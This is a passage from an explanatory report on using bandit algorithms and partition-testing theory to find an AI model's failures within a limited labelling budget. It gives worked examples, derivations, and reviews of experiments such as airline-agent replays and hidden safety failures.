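Region E starts with 40 failures among 100 inputs. Forty random labels remove 16 failures on average, which leaves 24 among 60, still 40%. The 41st label has the same 40% chance of finding a failure as the first, because every input is equally likely to come up in either position. The failure rate among the remaining inputs varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points after 40 labels, but it doesn't fall on average.

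A tester who doesn't know the 40% faces a subtler problem. A run of early failures suggests that the region is bad, but it has also used up some of the region's failures. To see how these effects combine, suppose that the tester's belief about a failure rate θ is Beta(a, b), and that each input in the region is independently a failure with probability θ. The number of failures in the region then has what statisticians call a *beta-binomial* distribution. After n<sub>r</sub> labels and f failures:

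1. The belief about θ becomes Beta(a + f, b + n<sub>r</sub> − f), exactly as in Thompson sampling.
2. For any given θ, the unlabelled inputs are independent of the labelled ones, so taking the labelled ones away changes nothing about them.
3. The next input therefore fails with a probability equal to the average of that belief:

$$P(\text{next input fails}) = \frac{a + f}{a + b + n_r}$$

The formula doesn't depend on the region's size, so it works even for a region with two inputs. Under Beta(1, 1), such a region is equally likely to hold zero, one or two failures. If the first label finds a failure, the chance that the region held two rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and the formula also gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1) = 2/3. The formula remains valid until every input in the region has been labeled, when the chance of finding another failure there drops to zero.

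So the ordinary Beta update needs no correction for depletion, except that the tester has to remove empty regions from the list. The order of the results doesn't matter either, which makes the discounted average hard to defend. If region E has produced 16 failures in 40 labels, the Bandit for Unknown Unknowns estimates a rate of 34% if the failures all came first and 46% if they all came last, even though the evidence about the remaining 60 inputs is the same in both cases.

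This argument depends on drawing inputs at random. When Bansal and Weld reran the bandit, they let it take the most promising input in each region first. Early labels then probably find more failures than later ones will, so discounting the early labels is reasonable.

### Exploring a small region

Discounting also affects exploration, and more strongly. A lower effective number of labels increases the allowance for uncertainty, so the Bandit for Unknown Unknowns tends to choose regions that it has nearly used up. In region E, the effective number peaks at about 37 after 63 labels, then falls to 5.2 after 99 labels, when only one input is left.

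Research on arms with a limited number of pulls takes the opposite approach. Féraud and Urvoy (2013), in *Exploration and exploitation of scratch games*, picture each arm as a stack of scratch cards with a known number of tickets and an unknown number of winners. Their application is online advertising, where a contract fixes how often a site shows each advertisement. The tickets come out without replacement, just as inputs do. The problem first appeared in *A Stochastic Bandit Algorithm for Scratch Games* (2012), which replaced the inequality behind UCB1 with Serfling's inequality, a tighter one for draws without replacement. If N<sub>r</sub> is the original size of the region, the allowance becomes

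$$\sqrt{\left(1 - \frac{n_r - 1}{N_r}\right)\frac{2 \ln n}{n_r}}$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the region empties. The next table compares the three allowances for region E after 200 labels in total, with the labels outside E split equally among the other four regions.

| Labels in region E | UCB1 | Bandit for Unknown Unknowns | Scratch-game UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
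| 80 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 96 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

Shrinking the allowance seems better. Exploration helps only if the tester can use what it reveals, and a region with four inputs left offers almost no opportunity to do so. The uncertainty about those four inputs is mostly due to chance.

The larger allowance can waste labels. In a region of 20 inputs with no failures, the effective number of labels never exceeds 7.7, so late in a 200-label search the region's allowance stays near 1.2 or above. Region E's total in the first row of the table is 0.40 + 0.58 = 0.98. The Bandit for Unknown Unknowns would therefore label all 20 clean inputs before returning to region E.

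Féraud and Urvoy also adapted Thompson sampling, using the beta-binomial distribution. They simulated 100 games with 210,314 tickets, of which 33,688 were winners, and played until the tickets ran out. Allowing for the limited tickets cut UCB1's average regret by 19%, from 2,030 to 1,648. It cut Thompson sampling's by only 2%, from 1,381 to 1,354, and ordinary Thompson sampling was ahead early in the search. This fits the derivation above, since the ordinary Beta update already gives the right chance for the next ticket. The gain was larger, about 16%, when half the games started late, which doesn't happen with a fixed pool.

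The 2017 experiments don't show whether discounting helps. The Bandit for Unknown Unknowns had the lowest regret on three of four datasets, but it differs from UCB1 in both the average and the allowance, and Lakkaraju and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. They also didn't compare their rule with Thompson sampling or the scratch-game rules. If the failures happened to lie in small regions, a rule that favours small regions would do well even if its reasoning were wrong. One such region, the white chihuahuas, did run out during their search.

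The discounted baselines, which used ρ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, were weak as well. With five or more regions and ρ = 0.5, the region that has waited longest always has an allowance at least 1.3 higher than any other. Rewards in these experiments run from −0.2 to 1, so the averages can differ by at most 1.2. The label results therefore can't affect the choice, and the rule gives each region equal turns. The same is true with ρ = 0.2.

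When the best region can run out, a tester also needs to know the second-best one. Féraud and Urvoy point out that a player has to explore again before the best game ends to know where to go next. In the five-region example, the first 100 labels could find all 40 failures in region E. The next 100 would find only about ten, and only if the tester already knew that region D was the next best. *Finite Continuum-Armed Bandits* (2020) covers a more extreme limit in which each arm can be pulled only once, as when a tester treats every input as its own region and relies on similarities between inputs.

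### Many failures, one fault

A search can also keep finding failures long after it has stopped finding anything new, as Bansal and Weld objected. For example, all 40 failures in region E might be white dogs. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest an extension in which a type of failure loses value once the tester has enough examples of it, for instance after telling the engineers about it.

The problem is worse for an agent, because the tester can run the same scenario again. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury give full credit for every repeated failure. With a budget of 50 runs, their contextual Thompson sampling produced about 43 or 44 failures, but one fault repeated 44 times would have scored the same as 44 different faults of equal impact. They acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more diverse ones.

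Their replay also limits how often a search can repeat a scenario, which a live test would not. Each scenario has only 6 to 17 recorded runs, so any search with 50 runs must try at least three scenarios. At larger budgets the failing scenarios run out, and the share of runs spent on scenarios that never fail rises from 2.2% with 300 runs to 23.4% with 700. With a live agent, Thompson sampling could stay on one failing scenario indefinitely. After five failures in five runs, its estimate of that scenario's failure rate is Beta(6, 1), with a mean of 86%.

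The coverage reward uses a similarity measure to give less credit for near-duplicates. Another approach is to sort failures into types and estimate the chance that the next label will reveal a new one.

### The Good–Turing estimate

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a version of this question while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose that a tester has labelled n<sub>r</sub> inputs from a region, and that U<sub>r</sub> types of failure have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next label reveals a new type is

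$$\hat{R}_r = \frac{U_r}{n_r}$$

If 20 labels reveal five failures, on three white dogs, one brown dog and one fox, two types of failure have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next label reveals a new type is 2/20 = 10%. The overall failure rate so far is 5/20 = 25%.

It may seem odd that the types seen once should measure the types not seen at all. But imagine that the tester had drawn the same 20 inputs in a different order. Any of them could have come last, and the last one would have revealed a new type only if nothing else in the sample shared its type. Two of the 20 inputs meet this condition. The share of such inputs is therefore a fair estimate of how often the twentieth label reveals something new. The chance for the twenty-first is slightly lower, by at most 1/n<sub>r</sub> on average when draws are independent. (The reordering argument needs only a random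 order, so it also works for draws without replacement.)

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove how far the estimate can be from the true chance R<sub>r</sub>. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\hat{R}_r - \frac{1}{n_r} - \varepsilon \le R_r \le \hat{R}_r + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = (1 + \sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n_r}}$$

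The bound assumes that draws are independent, but it holds however common or rare each type is. It is very loose for a tester. With 40 labels and δ = 5%, the margin ε is 0.80, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,550 labels. The estimate's error is often much smaller than ε, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

Two recent papers apply the same idea to other AI problems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a nearly identical bound in its analysis of arbitrary facts in training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from situations a system has never encountered to those where it has too few examples to be reliable.

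### Good-UCB

Bubeck and colleagues turn the estimate into a bandit rule. They developed it for power grid security, where an operator may have more than 100,000 possible faults, only minutes to simulate them, and several imperfect methods for choosing which ones to try. Each method is an arm, and finding a dangerous fault again earns no reward. For a tester, the arms are regions and the dangerous faults are types of failure.

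*Good-UCB* works as follows:

1. Label one input in every region.
2. For each region, count the failure types that have appeared exactly once in that region and nowhere else.
3. To choose label number t, calculate for each region

$$\frac{U_r}{n_r} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_r}}$$

4. Label a random input from the region with the highest value, record the type of any failure, and return to step 2.

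Return to the tester who has used 50 labels, ten in each region, and found four failures in region E and one in region D. Every rule that counts failures favoured region E for the next label. Now suppose that all four failures in region E are white dogs. The table traces region E's estimate as the labels come in, for one possible order of results:

| Labels in region E | Failures found | Observed failure rate | Good–Turing, if all failures are white dogs | Good–Turing, if every failure is a different type |
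|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The second white dog lowers the estimate to zero. Region D's single failure is still the only one of its type, so its estimate is 1/10. All five regions have ten labels and the same allowance, so Good-UCB picks region D whatever the value of C. With C = 0.5, region D scores 0.46 and the other four score 0.36. Region E, with four failures, now ties with region A, which has none. If the next five labels in region D find no failures, its score drops just below theirs and the search moves to another region.

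Leaving region E is a mistake if it also contains a second, rarer fault, which ten labels could easily miss. The allowance is there for this reason and will eventually bring the search back to E. Leaving is also a mistake if the tester wants all the white dogs, perhaps to retrain the model. Good-UCB suits a tester who wants a list of faults.

C matters a great deal in a short search. Bubeck and colleagues' guarantee uses C = (1 + √2)√3, or about 4.2. After 50 labels, that value would give each region an allowance of about 3.0 and leave the estimates almost no influence. Their main simulation used 0.5, which they still describe as conservative. In a second simulation, where interesting items were rare, they tried 0.1 and 0.02, and 0.02 seemed to work better.

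The guarantee compares Good-UCB with an oracle policy that knows every region's true chance of revealing something new and always picks the highest. It assumes that no type of failure occurs in more than one region. With K regions and t labels, Good-UCB then falls short of this policy, on average, by at most

$$17\sqrt{Kt \ln t} + 20\sqrt{Kt} + K + K\ln(t/K)$$

For five regions and 200 labels, this bound is about 1,900 failure types, although 200 labels can't reveal more than 200. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that the bound misses an important feature of the problem. If the search neglects a good region, it can still find the undiscovered types there later. A poor choice therefore delays discoveries, but the shortfall doesn't keep growing as it can in an ordinary bandit.

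For this reason, they also measure how long a search takes to leave only a small share λ of undiscovered items in each region. The first version of the work, by Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2011), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, had already shown that Good-UCB matches the oracle policy in the limit of very large regions. That result needs two more assumptions, namely that the regions are of equal size and that every item in a region is equally likely to come up. If q<sub>r</sub> is the share of interesting items in region r and N the number of items per region, the number of draws is about

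$$N \sum_{r:\,q_r > \lambda} \ln\frac{q_r}{\lambda} \quad \text{for Good-UCB}, \qquad N K \ln\frac{q_{\max}}{\lambda} \quad \text{for equal turns}$$

Their simulation had seven regions, with shares that halve from 51.2% down to 0.8%. For λ = 0.8%, the formulas give 14.6N draws for Good-UCB, about half the 29.1N for equal turns. In the simulation, Good-UCB clearly beat equal turns even with 128 items per region, but it was still clearly behind the oracle policy.

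These numbers are less relevant to a fixed pool than they look. The seven regions contain only 7N items, so a tester who removed each input after labelling it would have labelled everything in half the draws that Good-UCB needs. In the theory, the same item can be drawn repeatedly. That fits an agent that fails the same way on different runs, or a fault shared by many inputs, but not the individual inputs in a pool.

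Someone also has to decide which failures count as the same type, since an oracle that only marks outputs right or wrong doesn't provide this. If every failure gets its own type, U<sub>r</sub>/n<sub>r</sub> equals the observed failure rate and Good-UCB goes back to counting failures. If the types are too broad, Good-UCB abandons a region after two failures that have little in common. The same fault can also appear in more than one region. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury expect scenarios that share a policy or an operation to share ways of failing. Step 2 handles this by ignoring a type that has already appeared in another region, but the guarantee no longer applies, and even the oracle policy is then not always the best one.

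## When the search can beat random sampling

On average, a random sample of B labels finds B times the base rate. A tester who somehow knew every region's failure rate would do better by labelling the worst region until it was empty, then the next worst, and so on. No real search starts with that knowledge, so the gap between the two totals is roughly the most that a search can gain. The tester can estimate it before buying a single label. (In the calculations below every failure counts for one point, whatever its type.)

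### The largest possible gain

In the five-region example, random sampling finds 4.4 failures with 200 labels. The informed policy finds 50 (all 40 in region E and ten in region D), which is more than 11 times as many, but the advantage depends heavily on the budget:

| Labels | Random sampling | Informed policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 40 | 18.2 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 50 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 130 | 5.9 |
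| 3,000 | 66 | 170 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 | 110 | 190 | 1.7 |
| 9,000 | 198 | 215 | 1.1 |

The ratio falls because the worst regions run out. The informed policy's yield per label can't exceed the highest failure rate, p<sub>max</sub>, and its total can't exceed the number of failures in the pool. If the pool has N inputs and a base rate of p̄, the ratio is therefore at most

$$\min\left(\frac{p_{\max}}{\bar p},\; \frac{N}{B}\right)$$

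This gives the two cases in which a search has nothing to gain. If every region has the same failure rate, p<sub>max</sub> equals p̄ and the ratio is 1. As the budget approaches the size of the pool, N/B approaches 1, and a random sample that large finds nearly all the failures.

The size of the worst region matters as well as its failure rate. If region E had only ten inputs, it would contribute 4 failures, and spending the other 190 labels in region D would find 19 more.

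### How much of the gain survives exploration

A simple search would label ten inputs in each region, rank the regions by their observed failure rates, and use the other 150 labels on the regions in that order. The first 50 labels find 5.35 failures on average. If the ranking is right, the next 90 labels cover the rest of region E and find 36 more, and the last 60 go to region D and find 6. The total is about 47, which is less than three below what the search would find if it knew the ranking from the start.

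The tester may well get the ranking wrong, though. Region D shows no failures in its first ten labels 35% of the time, and it shows more failures than each of regions A, B and C only about 53% of the time. Even region E fails to rank first about one time in 20. A tester who never revised the ranking after those 50 labels would still find about 44 failures on average, ten times as many as with random sampling, mostly because region E's 40% failure rate is so easy to notice.

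### When the large regions fail most

If the regions keep their sizes but the pattern reverses, the model fails on 4% of region A, 2% of B, 1% of C, 0.5% of D and none of E. The base rate rises only slightly, from 2.2% to about 2.4%.

| Method, with 200 labels | Original rates | Reversed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Equal turns | 21.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten labels per region, then the observed ranking | 44 | 4.2 |
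| Ten labels per region, then the right ranking | 47 | 6.8 |
| Informed policy | 50 | 8.0 |

Equal turns and the simple search both do worse than random sampling here. 47% of the time, the simple search finds no failures in its first 50 labels and has to pick a region blindly. A rule that kept learning would recover some of the loss, but even the informed policy finds only 1.6 times as many failures as random sampling, which leaves little gain to offset the labels used for exploration.

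Why does the same rule do so well in one pool and so badly in the other? Let σ<sub>r</sub> be the *sampling rate* of region r, meaning the share of its N<sub>r</sub> inputs that the tester labels, and let σ = B/N be the rate for the whole pool. The expected difference from random sampling is then

$$\sum_r N_r\,(\sigma_r - \sigma)(p_r - \bar p)$$

A region adds to the sum if the tester samples it more heavily than average and the model fails there more often than average. With 40 labels in each region, the equal-turns method samples 1% of region A and 40% of region E, so it works best if the model fails most often in small regions.

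Software testers reached this result some time ago in work on *partition testing*, which divides a program's possible inputs into groups and runs some tests from each. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, restate the rule that partition testing finds at least as many failures as random testing, on average, if groups with higher failure rates are sampled at higher rates, and at most as many if those groups are sampled at lower rates.

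They also show how to compare two allocations when the tester knows only the order of the regions from worst to best. If one allocation gives at least as many tests as the other to the worst region, to the worst two together, and so on, it is at least as likely to find a failure. The second allocation can be turned into the first by moving tests from better regions to worse ones, which can only lower the chance that every test passes. For software, Chan and colleagues suggest guessing the order from each function's complexity or its record of past failures.

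By this reasoning, the best allocation would put every test in the worst region. Chan and colleagues say that testers never do this because a program with several faults is unlikely to have them all in one place, and testers often have to cover every function. A tester searching for a model's failures has the same reasons to use some labels in other regions.

Simulations in Hamlet and Taylor (1990), *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, show that partition testing's advantage over random testing depends on where the failures lie. When a group's size was unrelated to its failure rate, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. In one of these cases, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 groups. When random tests were made less likely to hit the groups with high failure rates, random testing fell from 90% as effective as partition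 testing to as low as 77%.

In another experiment, Hamlet and Taylor used 24 "hidden" groups and one exposed group, and kept the overall failure rate fixed. Partition testing was clearly better when each hidden group had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was significantly better when that chance was 0.1%. They conclude that partition testing gains an advantage only by sampling more heavily where failures can occur. Making the groups more uniform had much less effect.

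A tester who doesn't know whether small or large regions have higher failure rates can avoid guessing by dividing the pool into regions of equal size. Giving each region the same number of exploratory labels then samples them all at the same rate, so these labels find as many failures on average as random ones would. Later labels go to the regions with the most observed failures, whose failure rates are on average at least as high as the rest of the pool's. The regions need to be large compared with the number of exploratory labels. If each region held two inputs, one of them a failure, finding the failure would leave only an input the model gets right.

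### The cost of exploration

In a region where the model fails on a share p of the inputs, finding the first failure takes about 1/p labels on average, which is 2.5 labels at a failure rate of 40%, 10 at 10% and 100 at 1%. When p is small, the chance of finding no failure in 1/p labels is about 37%, and reducing it to 5% takes about three times as many labels.

With K regions, looking for one that fails at rate p therefore costs about

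$$\frac{K}{p}$$

labels. For five regions and a rate of 10%, the cost is 50 labels, which is what the simple search paid. For five regions and a rate of 4%, as in the reversed pattern, it is 125 of the 200 labels. With 25 regions at 1%, the cost is some 2,500 labels. A tester with 200 labels could put only eight in each of those regions and would find two failures in total, which is hardly enough to rank them.

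Seeing a failure is also easier than telling two regions apart. If the regions have failure rates p and q, the difference between their observed rates has a standard error as large as the true gap when each has received

$$\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

labels. This is about four labels for regions D and E, but 295 for regions that fail at 1% and 2%. The second comparison is rarely worth making with a small budget. Choosing the wrong one of those two regions for 200 labels would lose only two failures on average, although that is half of the possible yield.

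Bandit theory also offers guarantees that hold whatever the failure rates are. The best of these limit the regret to a constant times √(KB), which is about 32 failures for five regions and 200 labels if the constant is 1. In the reversed pattern, the informed policy finds only 8, so a search that found nothing at all would satisfy the guarantee. The limit says something useful only if it is smaller than B × p<sub>max</sub>, which requires

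$$B > \frac{K}{p_{\max}^2}$$

or 3,125 labels in the reversed pattern. The original pattern looks better, because 200 labels at region E's rate would yield 80 failures and a regret of 32 would leave 48. But region E has only 40 failures to find, and the guarantee assumes that arms never run out.

### Proportional allocation

A tester who knows nothing about where the failures are can use the regions more safely through proportional allocation, which gives each region a share of the labels equal to its share of the pool. With 200 labels, regions A to E get 80, 60, 40, 18 and 2. Every region is sampled at the same rate, so the expected number of failures found is the same as with random sampling, and the chance of finding at least one is never lower.

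*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces how this result developed. *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) proved it for groups of equal size that receive equal numbers of tests. Chen and Yu later extended it to groups of any size.

The proof is short if the draws are independent, which they are when the tester returns each input to the pool after labelling it. Let w<sub>r</sub> be region r's share of the pool.

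1. Random sampling misses every failure with probability (1 − p̄)<sup>B</sup>.
2. Proportional allocation puts w<sub>r</sub>B labels in region r, so it misses every failure with probability

$$\prod_r (1-p_r)^{w_r B} = \left[\prod_r (1-p_r)^{w_r}\right]^B$$

3. The expression in brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the regions' success rates, 1 − p<sub>r</sub>. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 1 − p̄.
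4. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, and the two are equal only if all the values are equal. Proportional allocation is therefore at most as likely as random sampling to miss everything, and strictly less likely if any two regions have different failure rates.

The improvement is usually small. The next table gives the chance of finding at least one failure with 100 labels, calculated as if draws were independent.

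| | Random sampling | Proportional allocation | Equal turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 89.2% | 90.6% | Almost 100% |
| Reversed rates | 91.6% | 91.7% | 78.2% |

Hamlet and Taylor work out the most favourable case, in which a tester puts one label in each of K equal regions and all the failures lie in one region. If K is 1/p̄, the model fails on every input in that region, so proportional allocation is certain to find a failure. Random sampling with the same K labels finds one with probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The advantage shrinks quickly with fewer regions. With 50 regions, random sampling is 79% as effective as proportional allocation when p̄ is 1%, and 98% as effective when p̄ is 0.1%.

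Other allocations can do much better, as equal turns does with the original rates, but they can also do worse. Chen and colleagues report a proof that proportional allocation is the only one that does at least as well as random sampling for every program. They don't claim it is the best allocation, and they say it doesn't suit a tester who wants better results and accepts the risk. Ntafos objected that it forces partition testing, the stronger method, to imitate random sampling, the weaker one. They answer that partition testing isn't always stronger, and that its strength comes mainly from a good division. If every region gets at least one label, the chance of finding a failure is at least as high as the worst region's failure rate.

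A region's share of the labels often isn't a whole number. With 50 labels, for example, region E would get half a label. Chen and colleagues recommend giving every region one label, then repeatedly adding a label to the region with the lowest sampling rate. Here, that gives the regions 19, 15, 10, 5 and 1 labels. Rounding breaks the strict guarantee, but in their simulations about 99% of these near-proportional allocations still beat random testing on average.

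Removing inputs from the pool after labelling them, as the searches in earlier sections do, also breaks the guarantee. Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000), in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, give an example with ten inputs in two halves, each containing one failure. Two random labels find a failure 37.8% of the time, while one label in each half does so only 36% of the time. After a correct first output, the random sampler faces two failures among nine inputs, but the other tester faces one among five. In a larger pool the difference almost vanishes. Leung and colleagues also consider 1,000 inputs with four failures and ten labels, where the chance is 3.946% for random sampling and 3.944% for proportional allocation. (The paper prints both figures ten times too high.)

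The theorem has recently been extended to *metamorphic testing*, which needs no oracle for individual outputs. It instead checks a relation between several outputs, for example that a program gives the same sine for x and x + 360°. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) prove in *PSALM* that choosing such tests proportionally is never worse than choosing them at random, however the tester divides them.

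Neither proportional allocation nor random sampling uses earlier results to choose later tests. Another theoretical limit suggests how much doing so could help. *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reports that a tester who knows the size and shape of the failing areas, but not their location, still needs at least half as many tests as random sampling to find the first failure. Methods that spread their tests evenly already come close to this limit.

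A gain much larger than a factor of two needs some information about where the failures are. In the five-region example, equal turns finds the first failure after about 10 labels, compared with 45 for random sampling, but this depends on the small regions failing most. With the failure rates reversed, it needs about 65 labels, compared with 41 for random sampling. Before the first failure, information about where the failures are has to come from how the tester drew the regions or from starting beliefs about them.

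### A checklist before the first label

A tester can make most of these calculations with rough guesses. They are worth repeating with pessimistic failure rates, because the answer may change.

1. **Multiply the budget by the likely base rate.** If a random sample would already find enough failures, there is no need for a search.
2. **Estimate what an informed policy would find.** This takes a guess at the size and failure rate of the worst regions. If the total is less than about twice that of random sampling, exploration could easily use up the gain, as it did with the reversed rates.
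3. **Divide the number of regions by the failure rate worth finding.** If K/p is more than about half the budget, draw fewer regions or look only for higher rates. With 200 labels and a target of 10%, this allows up to ten regions.
4. **Ask whether the suspect regions are small or large.** Equal turns is a good opening if they are small and a poor one if they are large. If there is no way to tell, make the regions equal in size.
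5. **Use proportional allocation if there is no reason to expect different failure rates.** It also suits a tester who can't afford to do worse than random sampling. Give every region at least one label where the budget allows.

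## What experiments have found

The calculations so far predict that a bandit search gains most when the budget is small and a few regions fail much more often than the rest. Published results broadly support this prediction. But the experiments differ in how they define success and what they compare the bandit with, and some of the largest gains depend heavily on those choices.

### Replaying an airline agent's runs

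Maji and Ghose Chowdhury published the most direct test in September 2026. They compared six rules on their 70 airline scenarios by replaying the 824 recorded runs instead of running the agent again for each rule. They shuffled the recordings within each scenario, and each time a rule picked a scenario, it received the next recording from that scenario. They repeated this with 30 shuffles, using the same ones for every rule so that none could win through a luckier order.

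Neither uniform allocation, which takes the scenarios in turn, nor random choice uses the results. One of the two epsilon-greedy rules (ε = 0.1) ranks scenarios by observed failure rate, and the other ranks them by that rate times the impact score. Ordinary and contextual Thompson sampling both use the impact scores. The table gives each rule's impact-weighted total as a percentage of the best possible total.

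| Rule | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Random | 23.9 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Epsilon-greedy, failure rate only | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy, impact × failure rate | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

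The percentages are relative to the best possible total, which assumes a tester who knows in advance which recordings are failures. A tester who knew only each scenario's failure rate would score below 100%, so the searches were closer to what is achievable than the percentages suggest.

At 50 runs, contextual Thompson sampling scored 215 points, about 3.5 times the 62 points scored by uniform allocation. Simple changes accounted for most of the difference. Ranking by observed failure rate added 104 points to the uniform total, and also using the impact scores added another 39. Replacing the resulting epsilon-greedy rule with contextual Thompson sampling added only 10 more.

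The more elaborate ingredients helped at different budgets. Context gave Thompson sampling an extra 11 points at 50 runs and ten at 100, and made no detectable difference after that. Thompson sampling's way of exploring paid off later. The contextual version beat the impact-weighted epsilon-greedy rule, which never explores any less, by 76 points at 300 runs and by 46 at 500. At 100 and 150 runs epsilon-greedy was a few points ahead, though that may be chance. (All these comparisons reshuffle the same recordings, so a small p-value rules out a lucky order but not a lucky set of scenarios.)

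The searches saved runs mainly by avoiding the 24 scenarios with no recorded failure. Uniform allocation spent 34% of its first 50 runs on them, compared with 5.5% for the impact-weighted epsilon-greedy rule and 2.8% for contextual Thompson sampling. These shares rise again at large budgets, once the failing scenarios run out. Some of the 24 may not be safe, because each scenario has only 6 to 17 recorded runs. A scenario that fails 10% of the time has a 53% chance of showing no failure in 6 runs and a 17% chance in 17 runs.

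The reported costs and failures per dollar imply that this agent failed in about 42% of all runs, far more often than most testers would expect. Uniform allocation finds about 22 failures in 50 runs at that rate, so no search could find even 2.5 times as many. Contextual Thompson sampling found about 44, or twice as many. The rest of the 3.5-fold gain comes from the impact scores, which averaged 4.9 points per failure for Thompson sampling and 2.9 for uniform allocation.

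Nearly nine in ten of the runs that contextual Thompson sampling chose were failures, so it must have quickly found scenarios that almost always fail. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current agents presumably fail less. If the worst of 70 scenarios failed only 20% of the time, finding it would take about 350 runs by the K/p estimate, and 50 would be too few unless the context helped locate it.

The test also covers a single domain and counts a repeat of a known failure as much as a new one. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury call replication on other benchmarks the most important next step. They also report a fivefold gain per dollar, but that figure includes only the cost of the simulated customer, about seven cents for 50 runs, and excludes the cost of the agent.

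### Failures behind clean results

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, also from September 2026, measures how often prompts that produce no failures in a few answers produce one in later answers. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each, and then another 150 times each. Of the prompts with no failure in the first five answers, 16% produced at least one in the later 150 for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma. The share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both rounds (7.50% and then 7.54% for Qwen), so one could not tell from the overall failure rate how many more prompts could fail.

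A tester who can't afford 150 answers for every clean prompt has to choose. A predictive model trained on the first round ranked the clean prompts, and its top tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, where a random tenth would contain 10%. Simpler rules came close:

| Ranking of the clean prompts | Qwen, relative to random | Gemma, relative to random |
|---|---|---|
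| Predictive model | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Average similarity to the five closest failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Longest prompt first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

The ranking is made once and later answers never change it, so this isn't a bandit search. The experiment does support sharing results between similar inputs. The size of the gain is less certain, since the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers. One flagged answer in 150 is enough for a prompt to count as failing, so occasional false alarms could cause many prompts to be wrongly counted as hidden failures.

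*ProbeLLM* uses a bandit rule that adds an allowance for uncertainty, similar to UCB1's but with an adjustable weight, to each branch's observed failure rate. When the search started from questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 38% of the tests and Llama 3.1 8B on 86%. These rates also depend on how hard the question writer makes its questions, so they don't measure the bandit rule's contribution. A cleaner test would compare them with the failure rates when the same question writer is given branches chosen at random.

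### Finding a classifier's weakest class

Ji and colleagues looked for a classifier's least accurate class on five test sets, including ImageNet and DBpedia, and ran each method 1,000 times. A method succeeded once it ranked the class with the lowest true accuracy first. The last two columns give the average share of the test set that each method had labelled by then.

| Dataset | Classes | Inputs | Random sampling | Thompson sampling |
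|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 50,000 | 96.9% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 10,000 | 81.1% | 24.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 20 | 7,500 | 53.9% | 16.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 26,000 | 90.5% | 82.8% |
| DBpedia (short texts) | 14 | 70,000 | 8.0% | 11.6% |

Thompson sampling used starting beliefs based on the model's confidence, while this random baseline did not. Random sampling with the same starting beliefs still needed 94.7% of ImageNet, so this difference explains little of the gain.

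The arms in SVHN are nearly alike, which makes the weakest class hard to identify. If two classes have failure rates of 5% and 4%, it takes about 860 labels from each before the standard error of the observed difference is as small as the true difference, and many more to be confident about the order. But a tester who only wants to collect failures would find just one fewer per 100 labels, on average, by choosing the wrong class. When the rates are close, identifying the weakest class is therefore harder than finding failures, and a poor result on SVHN is little evidence of how many failures the search would find.

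On DBpedia, the bandit needed about 8,100 labels to find the weakest class, while random sampling needed 5,600. A few very long searches can raise an average over runs, so a bandit that occasionally neglects the weakest class could need more labels on average even if it is usually quicker. When the task was to find the three weakest classes, the bandit needed 57% of the labels and random sampling needed 92%.

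All of these budgets are large. Even the 9.3% for ImageNet is 4,650 labels, 23 times the budget in the five-region example. That averages fewer than five labels per class, which is possible only because the search soon stops labelling most classes.

### The original bandit for unknown unknowns

Lakkaraju and colleagues ran the first experiments on this kind of search, using four datasets: two of 10,000 film sentences each, one of 50,000 Amazon reviews and one of 25,000 images of cats and dogs. Each search could label up to 20% of the pool, which consisted of the model's confident predictions of the critical class. The results are averages over 100 runs.

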